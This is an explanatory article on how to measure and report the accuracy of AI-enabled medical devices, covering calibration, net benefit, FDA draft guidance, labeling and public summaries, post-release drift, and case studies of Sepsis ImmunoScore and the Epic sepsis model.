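When the ECG tool moves from a hospital where 23.2% of patients have a weakened heart to one where 7% do, the formula multiplies each patient's predicted odds by about a quarter. A risk of 30% becomes 9.6%, just below the threshold for a scan. The formula assumes that ill patients are similar at both hospitals, and that healthy patients are too. If the second hospital sees milder disease, the corrected risks will be wrong, so it is better to base the correction on local data when there are enough.

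### Calibration in an enriched test set

Enrichment distorts calibration far more than discrimination. Suppose the sponsor keeps all 70 ill patients from the first table but only a random 70 of the 930 healthy ones. The accurate version gives 100 of the original patients a 12% risk. All 12 ill patients in this group would remain, but only about 7 of the 88 healthy ones would. The observed rate of illness in the group would then be about 64%, and the accurate version would seem to underestimate the risk badly.

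The sponsor can fix this by weighting the patients. Each healthy patient in the test set stands for 930 ÷ 70, or about 13, healthy patients in practice, so each should count 13 times in the O:E ratio, the intercept, the Brier score and the calibration plot. The slope and the AUC don't need the correction, because this kind of sampling shifts every patient's log-odds by the same amount.

The weights must come from a known sampling plan or a good outside estimate of prevalence, and any uncertainty in that estimate carries over to the calibration results. They work only if the sponsor sampled at random within the ill and healthy groups. If it deliberately added difficult cases, it needs to know how likely each kind of case was to enter the test set. A sponsor that can't work out these probabilities should check calibration in a separate group of consecutive patients.

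### Decision curve analysis

None of these statistics shows whether wrong risks lead to worse decisions. Van Calster and colleagues argue that good discrimination and good calibration together still aren't enough to conclude that a model can support a clinical decision. For that they recommend net benefit, which weighs the patients a tool correctly flags (TP) against its false alarms (FP):

net benefit = TP ÷ n − FP ÷ n × p ÷ (1 − p)

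Here n is the number of patients and p is the threshold risk. A doctor whose threshold is 10% is willing to scan nine healthy patients to find one who is ill, so each false positive counts one-ninth as much as a true positive.

At that threshold, the accurate version flags 50 ill patients and 200 healthy ones. Its net benefit is 0.050 − 0.200 ÷ 9, or 0.028. This is as good as finding 28 ill patients per 1,000 without any unnecessary scans. The halved version flags 20 ill patients and 30 healthy ones, and its net benefit is 0.017.

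Decision curve analysis repeats the calculation over a range of thresholds and compares the tool with scanning everyone and scanning nobody, which always has a net benefit of zero. The results here are per 1,000 patients:

| Threshold | Scan everyone | Accurate version | Halved version | Overconfident version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21 | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| 10% | −33 | 28 | 17 | 28 |
| 20% | −163 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
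| 50% | −860 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

Miscalibration causes harm only where it moves patients across the threshold. Halving the predicted risks makes no difference at a threshold of 5% or 20%, because the same patients stay above it. At 50%, which might suit a risky follow-up procedure, the overconfident version is worse than having no tool, since it would send 50 patients for the procedure, of whom only 20 would be ill.

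The main criticism of the method is that its results depend on a value judgment. The threshold determines both which patients get a scan and how many false alarms are acceptable for each detected case, and doctors and patients disagree about the acceptable number. Analysts usually respond by showing results for a range of thresholds that clinicians consider reasonable. For the ovarian tumor model ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians from different countries gave a range of 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold means accepting up to 19 false positives for each true positive, and a 40% threshold means accepting up to three for every two.

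This reply works well when one tool has the highest net benefit across the whole range of thresholds. If the curves cross, someone still has to choose a threshold. But the sponsor makes the same choice whenever it sets an operating point, and decision curve analysis at least makes the judgment explicit.

The formula also leaves out the burden of using the tool, which is small for software that reads an existing ECG but could matter for a tool that requires extra blood tests. Net benefit also depends on prevalence. In the enriched set of 70 ill and 70 healthy patients, the accurate version would have a net benefit of about 345 per 1,000 at the 10% threshold instead of 28. The sponsor should therefore calculate net benefit from sensitivity, specificity and a realistic prevalence.

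### Sepsis ImmunoScore

On April 2, 2024, the FDA authorized Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore through the De Novo route. Clinicians order it for adults in the emergency department or hospital who may have sepsis and have already had a blood culture ordered. It uses up to 22 measurements, including vital signs and blood tests, to produce a score from 0 to 100 and one of four risk categories for having sepsis or developing it within 24 hours.

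Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* reproduces the FDA's decision summary. The AUC was 0.81 (95% interval 0.76 to 0.86), against a goal of 0.75. Three physicians reviewed each patient's records to decide whether the patient had sepsis, and the main analysis used the majority's decision. The summary then gives the observed rate of sepsis in each category:

| Category | Score | Patients | With sepsis | Observed rate (95% interval) | Likelihood ratio |
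|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 12.2 | 232 | 7 | 3.0% (1.2% to 6.1%) | 0.11 |
| Medium | 12.2 to 30.6 | 157 | 20 | 12.7% (8.0% to 19.0%) | 0.53 |
| High | 30.6 to 87.2 | 276 | 101 | 36.6% (30.9% to 42.6%) | 2.09 |
| Very high | 87.2 to 100 | 33 | 23 | 69.7% (51.3% to 84.4%) | 8.33 |

The primary endpoint required the rate to rise from each category to the next, with no overlap between the confidence intervals for low and high, or between those for medium and very high. The software met this endpoint, which tests whether the categories are in the right order and far enough apart, but not whether the score matches the patient's risk.

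The summary warns clinicians not to interpret a score of 20 as a 20% chance of sepsis. Yet the developers tried to make the score a probability by using Platt calibration, which fits a logistic regression to the model's raw output. Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues write in *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* that this calibrated the predictions to the probability of sepsis.

The results suggest that the warning is necessary. If the score were a well-calibrated probability, at least 87% of patients in the very high category should have had sepsis. The observed rate was about 70%, and even the upper confidence limit, 84.4%, is below 87%. The clinical results don't include the average score in each category, so readers of the summary can't calculate the O:E ratio or draw a calibration plot.

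A difference in prevalence probably explains part of the gap. Bhargava and colleagues report that 32% of the patients in the development data had sepsis, compared with 22% at the three hospitals in the external validation. At 22% prevalence, a score of 87.2 would correspond to a risk of about 80% by the prevalence formula above.

Prevalence can't be the whole explanation, though. The developers set the boundary between low and medium so that 50% of patients without sepsis would score above it in the training data. At the validation hospitals, 59% of patients without sepsis (322 of 547) scored above it, and a change in prevalence alone wouldn't affect that share. The definition of sepsis also differed. An automated analysis of medical records identified sepsis in the development data, while physicians identified it in the validation data.

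A hospital with a different rate of sepsis might want to recalibrate the score, but according to Bhargava and colleagues, the FDA's authorization doesn't allow local calibration. The likelihood ratios are a partial substitute, since a clinician can combine them with an estimate of the patient's risk before the test. A clinician who thinks a patient has a 10% chance of sepsis and gets a very high result would raise the estimate to about 48%, well below the 70% observed in the study.

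The observed rates also combine patients who already had sepsis when the result came with patients who did not. Of the 151 patients with sepsis, 99 already had it. Among patients in the very high category who did not yet have it, 10 of 20 went on to develop it. For a patient who clearly doesn't have sepsis yet, 50% (interval 27% to 73%) is therefore a better estimate of the risk than 70%.

Later research on the score has still emphasized discrimination. Watson, Updike and López-Espina compared it with six other scores and blood markers, and found that it predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.80, versus 0.72 for SOFA, a standard measure of organ failure. This is good evidence that it ranks patients better than SOFA.

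The FDA's (2024) classification order, which sets binding special controls for this type of software, doesn't mention calibration. The controls require objective performance measures, such as sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and likelihood ratios. They also require testing of the "monotonicity of any device outputs presented as risk scores", meaning that the output should move consistently in one direction as risk rises. A tool that reported half of each patient's true risk would pass that test. The labeling must explain how to interpret the outputs, and the sponsor must show that users can do so correctly.

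Prenosis handled this reasonably well by reporting the observed rate for each category with its interval, which gives clinicians a rough calibration report they can use directly. But a number from 0 to 100 next to the word "risk" looks like a percentage, and a warning in the labeling is weak protection against that misreading. A sponsor in the same position could display only the category and its observed rate, or recalibrate the score on new patients and present it as a probability.

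### The FDA's requests and the statistical recommendations

In its 2025 draft, the FDA mentions risk calibration in three places. It asks sponsors to include "an explanation of any calibration of the model output" when they describe how they developed the model. It lists calibration analysis, along with survival analysis and discrimination analysis, among the methods that prognostic decision-support devices may need. It also includes calibration in the list of methods for continuous risk scores described earlier.

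To answer the request for an explanation, a developer describes what it did to the scores, such as Platt calibration. It doesn't have to show that the resulting risks are accurate, so Prenosis could have answered fully without reporting any observed rates. Like the explanation of thresholds, this explanation belongs in the non-public software description.

For risk categories like those of Sepsis ImmunoScore, the draft separately recommends reporting the risks before and after the test, and likelihood ratios. Its example metrics for labeling include the AUC but not calibration, and the accuracy measures in its example model card also omit calibration. A sponsor could therefore follow the draft's examples and sell software that displays a percentage without telling users whether the percentage is right. But the draft also recommends that labeling explain what the output means, and it would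 be hard to explain a 30% risk honestly without evidence that about 30% of patients given that risk have the condition.

| | FDA's 2025 draft | Collins and colleagues | Van Calster and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advice on device submissions | Guideline for reporting studies of prediction models | Advice on choosing performance measures |
| Discrimination | ROC curve among the methods for risk scores | Part of evaluating a model | AUC essential |
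| Calibration | Calibration plot among the methods for risk scores | Part of evaluating a model, best shown with a smoothed plot | Calibration plot essential |
| Effect on decisions | Decision curve analysis among the methods for risk scores | Part of evaluating a model, for example with decision curve analysis | Measure such as net benefit, with decision curve analysis, essential |

The three documents name almost the same methods but differ mainly in how strongly they recommend them. The FDA offers calibration plots as an option, whereas the statisticians treat calibration as a basic part of any evaluation. Collins and colleagues and Van Calster and colleagues agree, but not independently, since their papers share six authors. The 2025 review of heart-attack and unstable-angina models, however, takes a similar view. It considers calibration at least as important as discrimination in clinical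 practice and notes that few studies use decision curve analysis.

When software displays a probability, the clinician acts on that number, so the statisticians' position is more convincing than the FDA's wording, which makes reporting calibration optional.

A sponsor whose software displays a risk should therefore submit a calibration plot even while the guidance is a draft, with the O:E ratio and the slope, each with a confidence interval. The sponsor should also report results for each hospital, because predicted risks that are too high at one site and too low at another can average out to an O:E ratio of 1.

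The draft's sections on validation don't give a pass mark for calibration, so the sponsor would have to propose and justify one. One option would be to require the whole confidence interval for the O:E ratio to lie between 0.8 and 1.25. At a prevalence of 7%, the test set would need about 200 patients with the condition to give a perfectly calibrated tool an 80% chance of passing. The 322 ill patients planned for the ECG tool's sensitivity goal would be enough, provided the sponsor hadn't enriched the test set.

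## Explaining performance to clinicians and the public

A cardiologist who uses the ECG tool will probably never read the submission to the FDA. The cardiologist can learn about the tool's accuracy in four places:

| Where | Who mainly reads it | What governs it |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling | Clinicians and hospital buyers | 21 CFR part 801 and any special controls |
| User interface | The clinician dealing with a patient | FDA review of the device |
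| Model card | Clinicians, buyers and patients | Optional |
| Public summary | Anyone | Required for most authorizations |

### What labeling has to contain

The labeling of a prescription device must enable a licensed practitioner to use the device safely and for its intended purposes. In its 2025 draft, the FDA suggests that giving clear information about the model and its performance is one way to meet this requirement.

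Special controls can be more specific. For software that helps characterize possible cancers, section 892.2060(b)(2) lists eight items, which appear in eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*. The labeling must contain:

- a detailed description of the patients the device is for
- the intended reading protocol, such as whether the clinician looks at the image before seeing the output
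- the intended user and recommended training
- the inputs and outputs
- the compatible imaging hardware and protocols
- warnings and limitations, including situations in which the device may fail or perform below its expected level
- detailed instructions for use
- a detailed summary of the performance testing

The summary of testing has to cover the methods, the dataset, the results and "sub-analyses on case distributions stratified by relevant confounders", such as disease stage or imaging equipment. It makes sense for a sponsor to publish the software's accuracy in each of these groups, although the quoted phrase could mean only the number of cases in each. The number of early-stage tumors in a test set is of little use to a radiologist without the software's accuracy on them. The sponsor should already have these results, because the regulation requires enough cases to estimate accuracy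 in important groups.

The labeling list doesn't name any accuracy measure or mention confidence intervals. The regulation's examples, such as the ROC plot and sensitivity, apply to the evidence the sponsor submits, so a label could satisfy the list as written without including any of them.

The FDA's draft fills much of this gap, though only with recommendations. Besides the confidence intervals and the subgroup and operating-point results mentioned earlier, the FDA recommends that the labeling describe the study behind the figures, including its sites, sample size, reference standard, primary endpoints and the success criteria set in advance. Clinicians may find the success criteria more useful than they expect, because a sensitivity of 84% is above a goal of 75% but below a goal of 90%.

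Labeling should also list all known limitations, even those too minor for a formal warning. In the FDA's example, the training data include only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. A clinician would want to know that if the model suggested the rare form as a diagnosis.

Following these recommendations can produce many estimates. If the ECG tool has three operating points and its sponsor reports sensitivity and specificity for two sexes, six age bands, six racial groups, five hospitals and four makes of ECG machine, there will be 138 estimates, each with an interval. But the FDA wants users to find important information quickly. The sponsor could put the overall results on the first page, along with the results for any group in which the tool does clearly worse, and put the rest in a table that readers can expand on screen.

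Installation instructions can affect a model's accuracy. In an example from the FDA, a hospital and a manufacturer both store a field called "sex", but it means sex at birth in one system and self-reported sex in the other. If the model uses that field, the labeling has to define it, or the hospital may enter data that differ from those in the validation study.

### What clinicians see on the screen

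A warning deep in a user manual is easy to miss. The FDA advises sponsors to give users information when they need it, which for software often means on the screen. So that reviewers can judge this, the submission should show the interface and the order in which users see information, for example with drawings, a video and sample reports covering the range of expected results. A sample report also shows whether the ECG tool's "30" looks like a score or a percentage.

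The FDA cautions that disclosing a significant clinical risk to users, including poor performance in a subgroup, may not be enough to control it. In the earlier subgroup example, the ECG tool missed about a third of the ill patients aged 75 and over. If only the manual mentions this, a negative result for an 80-year-old looks as reassuring as one for a 50-year-old. The maker could add a warning to negative results for older patients, but it would be better to improve the model or exclude these patients from the intended use.

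Some programs explain a result with a heatmap, which highlights the parts of an image or signal that most influenced it. A heatmap may make a wrong result look well founded, and the FDA warns that such displays can significantly mislead users unless the sponsor has designed them well and tested them with intended users.

### Model cards

A model card puts a short, structured description of the model in one place. The FDA suggests it as a way to present information that may already be in the labeling or the public summary, but doesn't require one and says sponsors shouldn't treat its example as a template. By contrast, ONC has required source attributes for certified health records.

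The example card covers the device and its version, the intended users and patients, performance and limitations, risk management, and development. For accuracy, it lists sensitivity, specificity and predictive values with 95% confidence intervals. It also has fields for the reproducibility of the output, known biases and failure modes, and groups poorly represented in the data.

The FDA's completed card for its fictitious Disease X product has the right headings but omits information a clinician needs. It gives a PPV of 55.3% without the prevalence in the validation study. The counts per 1,000 patients, which would make the PPV easier to interpret, are elsewhere in the summary.

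The card also warns that performance may be uncertain in patients under 40, who made up only 10% of the validation study, or about 2,500 people. It doesn't mention Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients, although the study included only about 75 of them. The study excluded patients with pacemakers, but the card notes this only under the exclusion criteria. The indications for use cover patients over 22, with no exception for those with pacemakers. A doctor who read only the indications might use the software on a patient with a pacemaker, for whom the study provides no evidence.

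The FDA says research has shown that model cards can increase users' trust and understanding, but it doesn't cite a study. It also says that appropriate transparency information has more than doubled people's willingness to use a device. Neither trust nor willingness is a good measure of a card's success, because an effective card should make doctors less willing to use a tool that performs poorly at their hospital.

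### Public summaries

The rules for the public document depend on the route to market. A 510(k) sponsor can submit a summary, which must contain enough detail to explain why the FDA found the device substantially equivalent. It can instead submit a "510(k) statement" promising to supply safety and effectiveness information on request, which is much less convenient for a hospital comparing ten products. For a PMA, the FDA publishes a detailed summary of the safety and effectiveness information behind its decision, and for a De Novo request it publishes a decision summary.

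The FDA recommends that the summary of an AI-enabled device state that the device uses AI, explain how it does so, and identify the class of model and its limitations. It should describe the training and validation data, compare them with the patients expected in practice, and explain how the sponsor kept the two datasets independent. The summary should also give the statistical confidence of the predictions and any plans to update the model. Sponsors can leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

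This list doesn't name sensitivity, specificity or the AUC, so a sponsor could follow it closely and still publish a summary with more about the model's architecture than about how often the model is wrong. The FDA does advise sponsors who don't use a model card to consider including the information one would contain, which would include these measures.

### Percentages and counts of patients

A sponsor can give the same results as probabilities or as counts of patients, and clinicians will probably find the counts easier to use.

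A doctor can work out the PPV more easily from counts than from probabilities. For the version of the ECG tool that displays an accurate risk, the probabilities at the 10% threshold are a prevalence of 7%, a sensitivity of 71% and a false positive rate of 22%. In counts, 70 of 1,000 patients have a weakened heart, and the tool flags 50 of them along with 200 of the other 930. The PPV is the 50 correctly flagged patients divided by all 250 flagged, or 20%.

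Even so, a sponsor should print the PPV next to the counts instead of leaving busy clinicians to calculate it.

### What the ROC plot adds for a clinician

An ROC plot shows how performance would change at a different threshold, which a table of results at one threshold does not. Suppose a cardiologist is unhappy that the ECG tool misses 20 patients per 1,000. The curve shows that a lower threshold would raise sensitivity from 71% to 86%, but also raise the false positive rate from 22% to 47%. Per 1,000 patients, the tool would find 10 more who are ill but lead to 240 more unnecessary scans.

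The plot can also prevent an unfair comparison. A competitor might advertise a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 53%. That point lies on the ECG tool's curve, so the competitor's higher sensitivity may come from a lower threshold rather than a better ability to tell who has the disease.

The plot can also mislead readers, mainly because it doesn't show prevalence. Its two axes are the same length, but in this example a tenth of the vertical axis represents 7 patients and a tenth of the horizontal axis represents 93. A point close to the left edge can therefore mean many false alarms. Clinicians may also take an AUC of 0.79 to mean that a flagged patient has a 79% chance of being ill, when the chance here is 20%.

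Some real products have a high AUC but perform poorly at the threshold in use. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found that most devices with a high AUC also had high sensitivity, but a few had very low sensitivity or specificity.

The ROC curve is probably most useful to the people who choose the product and its settings. The FDA includes purchasers and administrators among the users whose needs a sponsor should consider. A cardiologist who can't change the threshold needs the counts at that threshold more than the rest of the curve.

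### A one-page presentation

The maker of the ECG tool could fit all of this on one page. Suppose it tested the risk-displaying version on 5,000 consecutive patients, 350 of whom had a weakened heart, with the same pattern of results as before. The page could open with this summary:

> Of 1,000 patients like those we tested, 70 have a weakened heart. The tool recommends an ultrasound for 250. Of these, 50 have a weakened heart and 200 do not. The tool misses the other 20 patients with a weakened heart.

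Below the summary, the left half of the page would show the ROC curve, with a large dot at the threshold in use and smaller ones at the alternatives. Each dot would carry its threshold, because neither axis shows it. A small table under the plot would turn the dots into patients:

| Risk threshold | 1 minus specificity | Sensitivity | Found per 1,000 | Missed per 1,000 | Unnecessary scans per 1,000 |
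|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.47 | 0.86 | 60 | 10 | 440 |
| **10% (in use)** | **0.22** | **0.71** | **50** | **20** | **200** |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.54 | 38 | 32 | 112 |
| 30% | 0.03 | 0.29 | 20 | 50 | 30 |

The right half would show the calibration plot. This table gives the values behind it:

| Risk on the screen | Patients tested | With a weakened heart | Observed frequency (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
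| 2% | 2,500 | 50 | 2% (1.5% to 2.6%) |
| 4% | 1,250 | 50 | 4% (3.0% to 5.2%) |
| 12% | 500 | 60 | 12% (9.4% to 15.1%) |
| 18% | 500 | 90 | 18% (14.9% to 21.6%) |
| 40% | 250 | 100 | 40% (34.1% to 46.2%) |

For an individual patient, the calibration table is more informative than the PPV. The PPV of 20% is an average over everyone the tool flags, but some of those patients have a risk of 12% and others a risk of 40%. A cardiologist who sees "40%" on the screen can check in the table that about 40 in 100 patients with that predicted risk had the condition.

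The usual statistics can go at the bottom in smaller type:

- **Sensitivity:** 71.4% (66.5% to 75.9%)
- **Specificity:** 78.5% (77.3% to 79.7%)
- **PPV:** 20.0% (17.9% to 22.3%)
- **NPV:** 97.3% (96.8% to 97.8%)
- **AUC:** 0.79 (0.77 to 0.82)
- **Observed-to-expected ratio:** 1.0 (0.90 to 1.11)

The page also needs a line about where the figures don't apply. For example, at a hospital where only 2% of patients had a weakened heart, the PPV would drop to about 6%. The line could also name any groups that the study left out or for whom the tool performs worse, and link to the full subgroup tables.

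This design may look clear and still confuse users, so the sponsor should test it. When a sponsor relies on information to control a risk, the FDA recommends showing that users can find and apply that information. The sponsor could give some cardiologists this page and others a standard table of percentages, then ask both groups the same questions. These could include how many of 100 flagged patients have a weakened heart, what would happen at a threshold of 3%, and whether a negative result should rule out a scan for a patient with severe symptoms. For complex devices, the FDA suggests a small clinical study of how users interpret the output and what they do next.

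### What public summaries have disclosed

The public information about most products is far less detailed than this page. Windecker and colleagues examined all 903 devices on the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices up to August 31, 2024, using the FDA's website and the summaries attached to each entry. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices and stated that there had been none for 218. For the other 180, the summaries didn't indicate whether there had been one.

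| Information in the summary | Devices | Share of the 505 with a clinical study | Share of all 903 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 183 | 36.2% | 20.3% |
| Specificity | 176 | 34.9% | 19.5% |
| AUC | 82 | 16.2% | 9.1% |
| Information on sex subgroups | 145 | 28.7% | 16.1% |
| Information on age subgroups | 117 | 23.2% | 13.0% |

The last column is calculated from the counts. It isn't a fair measure of how many sponsors withheld accuracy results, because the FDA's list includes products, such as measurement software, that have no natural sensitivity or AUC. A better audit would group the products by type of output and check each group for the measures that suit it.

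The share of summaries that reported accuracy separately may be lower than 29% for sex and 23% for age. The audit recorded whether summaries gave information on men and women or on age groups, and some of these summaries may have described who took part without reporting accuracy for each group.

Windecker and colleagues didn't list confidence intervals or calibration among the items they collected, so their audit doesn't show how often either was reported. Reporting practices vary across the summaries of Annalise Enterprise, HALO and Sepsis ImmunoScore, but three products are too few to show how common any practice is.

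Summaries also left out the study design for 259 of the 505 studies. Of the rest, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective without randomization and 12 were randomized. Readers will find a sensitivity of 95% hard to interpret if they don't know whether the patients came from consecutive hospital visits or from a selected archive.

Summaries for an earlier set of 691 devices had similar gaps. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 82% didn't report the number of sites and 53% didn't report the sample size. Only 31 (4.5%) described the study population's demographics. Reported sample sizes ranged from 5 to 374,160, with a median of 300. If half of 300 patients had the condition and the software detected 86% of them, the confidence interval for sensitivity would run from about 80% to 91%, and a reader shown only "86%" wouldn't see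 that uncertainty.

The recall data in the 903-device audit are weak evidence that products without a published study perform worse. Of the devices still on the market, 57% had reported a clinical study, compared with 30% of the 43 recalled ones. But two-thirds of the recalled devices combined software with hardware, compared with about a quarter of the others, and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to diagnostic accuracy.

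Newer research has looked beyond accuracy. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* examined whether there was public evidence that the devices benefit patients, rather than which statistics their summaries contained. epocrates' *AI medical device clearance skips outcomes data* (2026) concluded that clinicians should treat FDA clearance as a minimum standard, not as evidence of benefit. That is sound advice, but it is unfair to fault a public summary for omitting an outcome trial that the 510(k) route doesn't normally require.

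### What the FDA sees and the public doesn't

The main defense of the FDA is that these audits cover only public documents. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*, the agency acknowledges that its list provides "releasable information" and omits most of what sponsors submit. FDA reviewers may therefore have seen an AUC that is missing from the public summary. In AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, the researchers who studied 1,357 devices agree that the absence of public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep", but add that clinicians can't read the agency's non-public information.

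This defense is convincing for the FDA's decisions, but it doesn't help a hospital that needs a missing figure, such as HALO's accuracy on Philips scanners. Commercial confidentiality explains why a sponsor might withhold details of its algorithm, but it is a poor explanation for withholding sensitivity or a confidence interval, since competitors publish both.

The list may also make disclosure look better than it is. According to AuntMinnie, the FDA identified devices mainly from AI-related terms in their summaries or classifications. A device whose summary never mentions AI could be missing from the list and from any audit based on it. The FDA's simplest recommendation, to state plainly that the device uses AI, is therefore more useful than it might seem.

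### What STARD-AI asks authors to publish

Journals have their own standards for reporting this evidence. STARD-AI, which Sounderajah and colleagues published in 2025, extends the STARD 2015 checklist to diagnostic accuracy studies of AI. TRIPOD+AI covers prediction models, so a study of a product that displays a risk may need both.

The STARD 2015 checklist includes a cross-tabulation of the test's results against the reference standard. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a systematic review, shows why this is useful. Many of the studies it covers didn't report enough measures to fill in a two-by-two table. When a study lacked the table, the reviewers rebuilt it from the sensitivity, the specificity and the numbers of patients with and without the condition, which a reader can't do with only an AUC.

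STARD-AI adds questions about the data and the algorithm. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* says it emphasizes where the dataset came from, how experts annotated it, how the developers processed the data and built the algorithm, and how the software performed on external data. It also covers fairness and transparency. STARD-AI concerns what authors publish. The FDA asks for much of the same information in its draft, but a sponsor can put some of it in parts of the submission that the public never sees.

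*Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* notes that the length of the STARD-AI guideline may discourage authors, that the guideline lacks detailed instructions for them, and that its effect depends on whether researchers, journals and regulators adopt it. It also can't improve studies that never reach a journal. In the 691-device audit, about 61% of devices had no associated peer-reviewed publication, so for most products a STARD-AI table of results would be most useful in the public summary.

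## Checking performance after release and after changes

The ECG tool's performance figures can be accurate at release but no longer hold a year later, even if the software is the same, because the patients, the machines or the doctors' habits have changed. Developers call this drift. The FDA points out in *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), a request for comment, that retrospective tests and static benchmarks aren't designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions.

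### Why accuracy changes after release

The request for comment and the FDA's 2025 draft list several causes, and most of them could affect the ECG tool:

- **Patients and prevalence:** The hospital starts recording ECGs before routine surgery, so the tool analyzes many more healthy people.
- **Equipment and data:** New ECG machines filter the signal differently, or a software update turns missing ages into zeros.
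- **Clinical practice:** Cardiologists adopt a new guideline that defines a weakened heart differently.
- **Users:** Doctors get tired of false alarms and start ignoring flags, so they find fewer cases even though the tool flags as many as before.

Clinicians can also change the performance figures by acting on the software's alerts. Suppose 60 of 1,000 hospital patients would develop sepsis without early treatment, and a program flags 40 of them along with 60 others. Its sensitivity is 67% and its PPV is 40%. If doctors treat the flagged patients early and prevent 10 cases, the hospital will record sepsis in only 30 of the 100 flagged patients and in 50 patients overall. Sensitivity appears to have dropped to 60% and PPV to 30%, although the program is working as intended. If a developer retrained the model on these records, it could then rate patients like those 10 as low risk.

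The FDA warns in its draft that users may be slow to notice a real decline in performance. In a highly automated process, few people look at individual results. When the software predicts a future event, the doctor who sees the prediction may not be the one who sees what happens to the patient.

### Two kinds of drift in the same tool

The version of the ECG tool that displays an accurate risk had an AUC of 0.79 at release, and hospitals scan anyone with a risk of 10% or more. The table shows how many patients in each risk group have a weakened heart at release and after two separate changes. In the first change, a hospital tests twice as many healthy patients, who resemble the earlier healthy ones. In the second, it buys new ECG machines that blur the features the model relies on.

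| Risk on the screen | At release | More healthy patients | New ECG machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 of 500 (2%) | 10 of 990 (1.0%) | 18 of 500 (3.6%) |
| 4% | 10 of 250 (4%) | 10 of 490 (2.0%) | 14 of 250 (5.6%) |
| 12% | 12 of 100 (12%) | 12 of 188 (6.4%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| 18% | 18 of 100 (18%) | 18 of 182 (9.9%) | 14 of 100 (14%) |
| 40% | 20 of 50 (40%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |
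| **AUC** | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| **Observed-to-expected ratio** | 1.0 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| **Sensitivity at 10%** | 71% | 71% | 54% |
| **PPV at 10%** | 20% | 11% | 15% |

When more of the patients are healthy, the tool ranks people as well as before, so the AUC stays at 0.79. But it predicts about 127 cases when there are 70. The hospital scans 370 patients whose displayed risk is 12% or 18% but whose actual risk is below the hospital's 10% threshold. Recalibration would fix this.

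With the new machines, the tool still predicts the right total number of cases, but it is worse at telling ill patients from healthy ones and misses 32 of the 70 ill patients instead of 20. Recalibration can correct the displayed risks, but it can't restore the lost information, so the maker would have to retrain the model or stop supporting those machines.

A hospital that only counted flags would probably miss both problems, because the tool flags 25% of patients at release, 23% after the change in patients and 25% after the change in machines. To detect the drift, someone has to find out which patients were ill.

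### The Epic sepsis model

The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-known example of software that was less accurate elsewhere than its published figures indicated. Epic supplied it with its electronic health record software, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model gave each inpatient a score that rose with the estimated risk of sepsis. The FDA had not authorized it, so no regulator had checked Epic's figures before hospitals began relying on them.

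In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They applied it to adults admitted to the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), the study covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalizations, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis.

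Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a score of 6 or higher, a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%. It still raised alerts for 18% of hospitalizations, or roughly 6,900. Only about 12% of those involved sepsis, so clinicians would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. With such a low AUC, no other threshold would have kept both missed cases and false alarms low.

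Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported Epic's reply that the model's purpose was to find patients whom clinicians might otherwise miss. That is a fair test of usefulness, because an alert about a patient already on antibiotics adds little, but the model didn't do well on it either. It flagged only about 180 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had missed, or 7% of the sepsis cases, and the hospital would have received nearly 40 alerts for each of them.

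Much of the gap in AUC may come from different definitions of sepsis. The Michigan team used criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and from Medicare. NHLBI describes Epic's definition as based on sepsis-related treatment and care. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the study's senior author describes it as based on billing codes alone. The senior author says Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis", but that its definition is imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. A definition based on treatment also allows a model to score well by detecting that doctors have already started treating sepsis.

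The study is strong evidence that a hospital can't assume a developer's AUC will apply to its own patients and its own definition of the disease. Other external tests of the model's first version gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The Michigan study is weak evidence of drift in the strict sense, because nobody had measured the model there earlier with the same definition.

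Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version was a regression model with the same fixed coefficients at every hospital, while the second combines many decision trees, uses the standard Sepsis-3 clinical definition and trains on each hospital's own data. Because each hospital's model is now different, an AUC from one hospital is an even weaker guide to performance at another.

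The second version appears to rank patients considerably better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays at four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. But performance varied a good deal between institutions, the PPV was low and the alert burden was high. The paper recommends that hospitals validate the model locally and silence some alerts.

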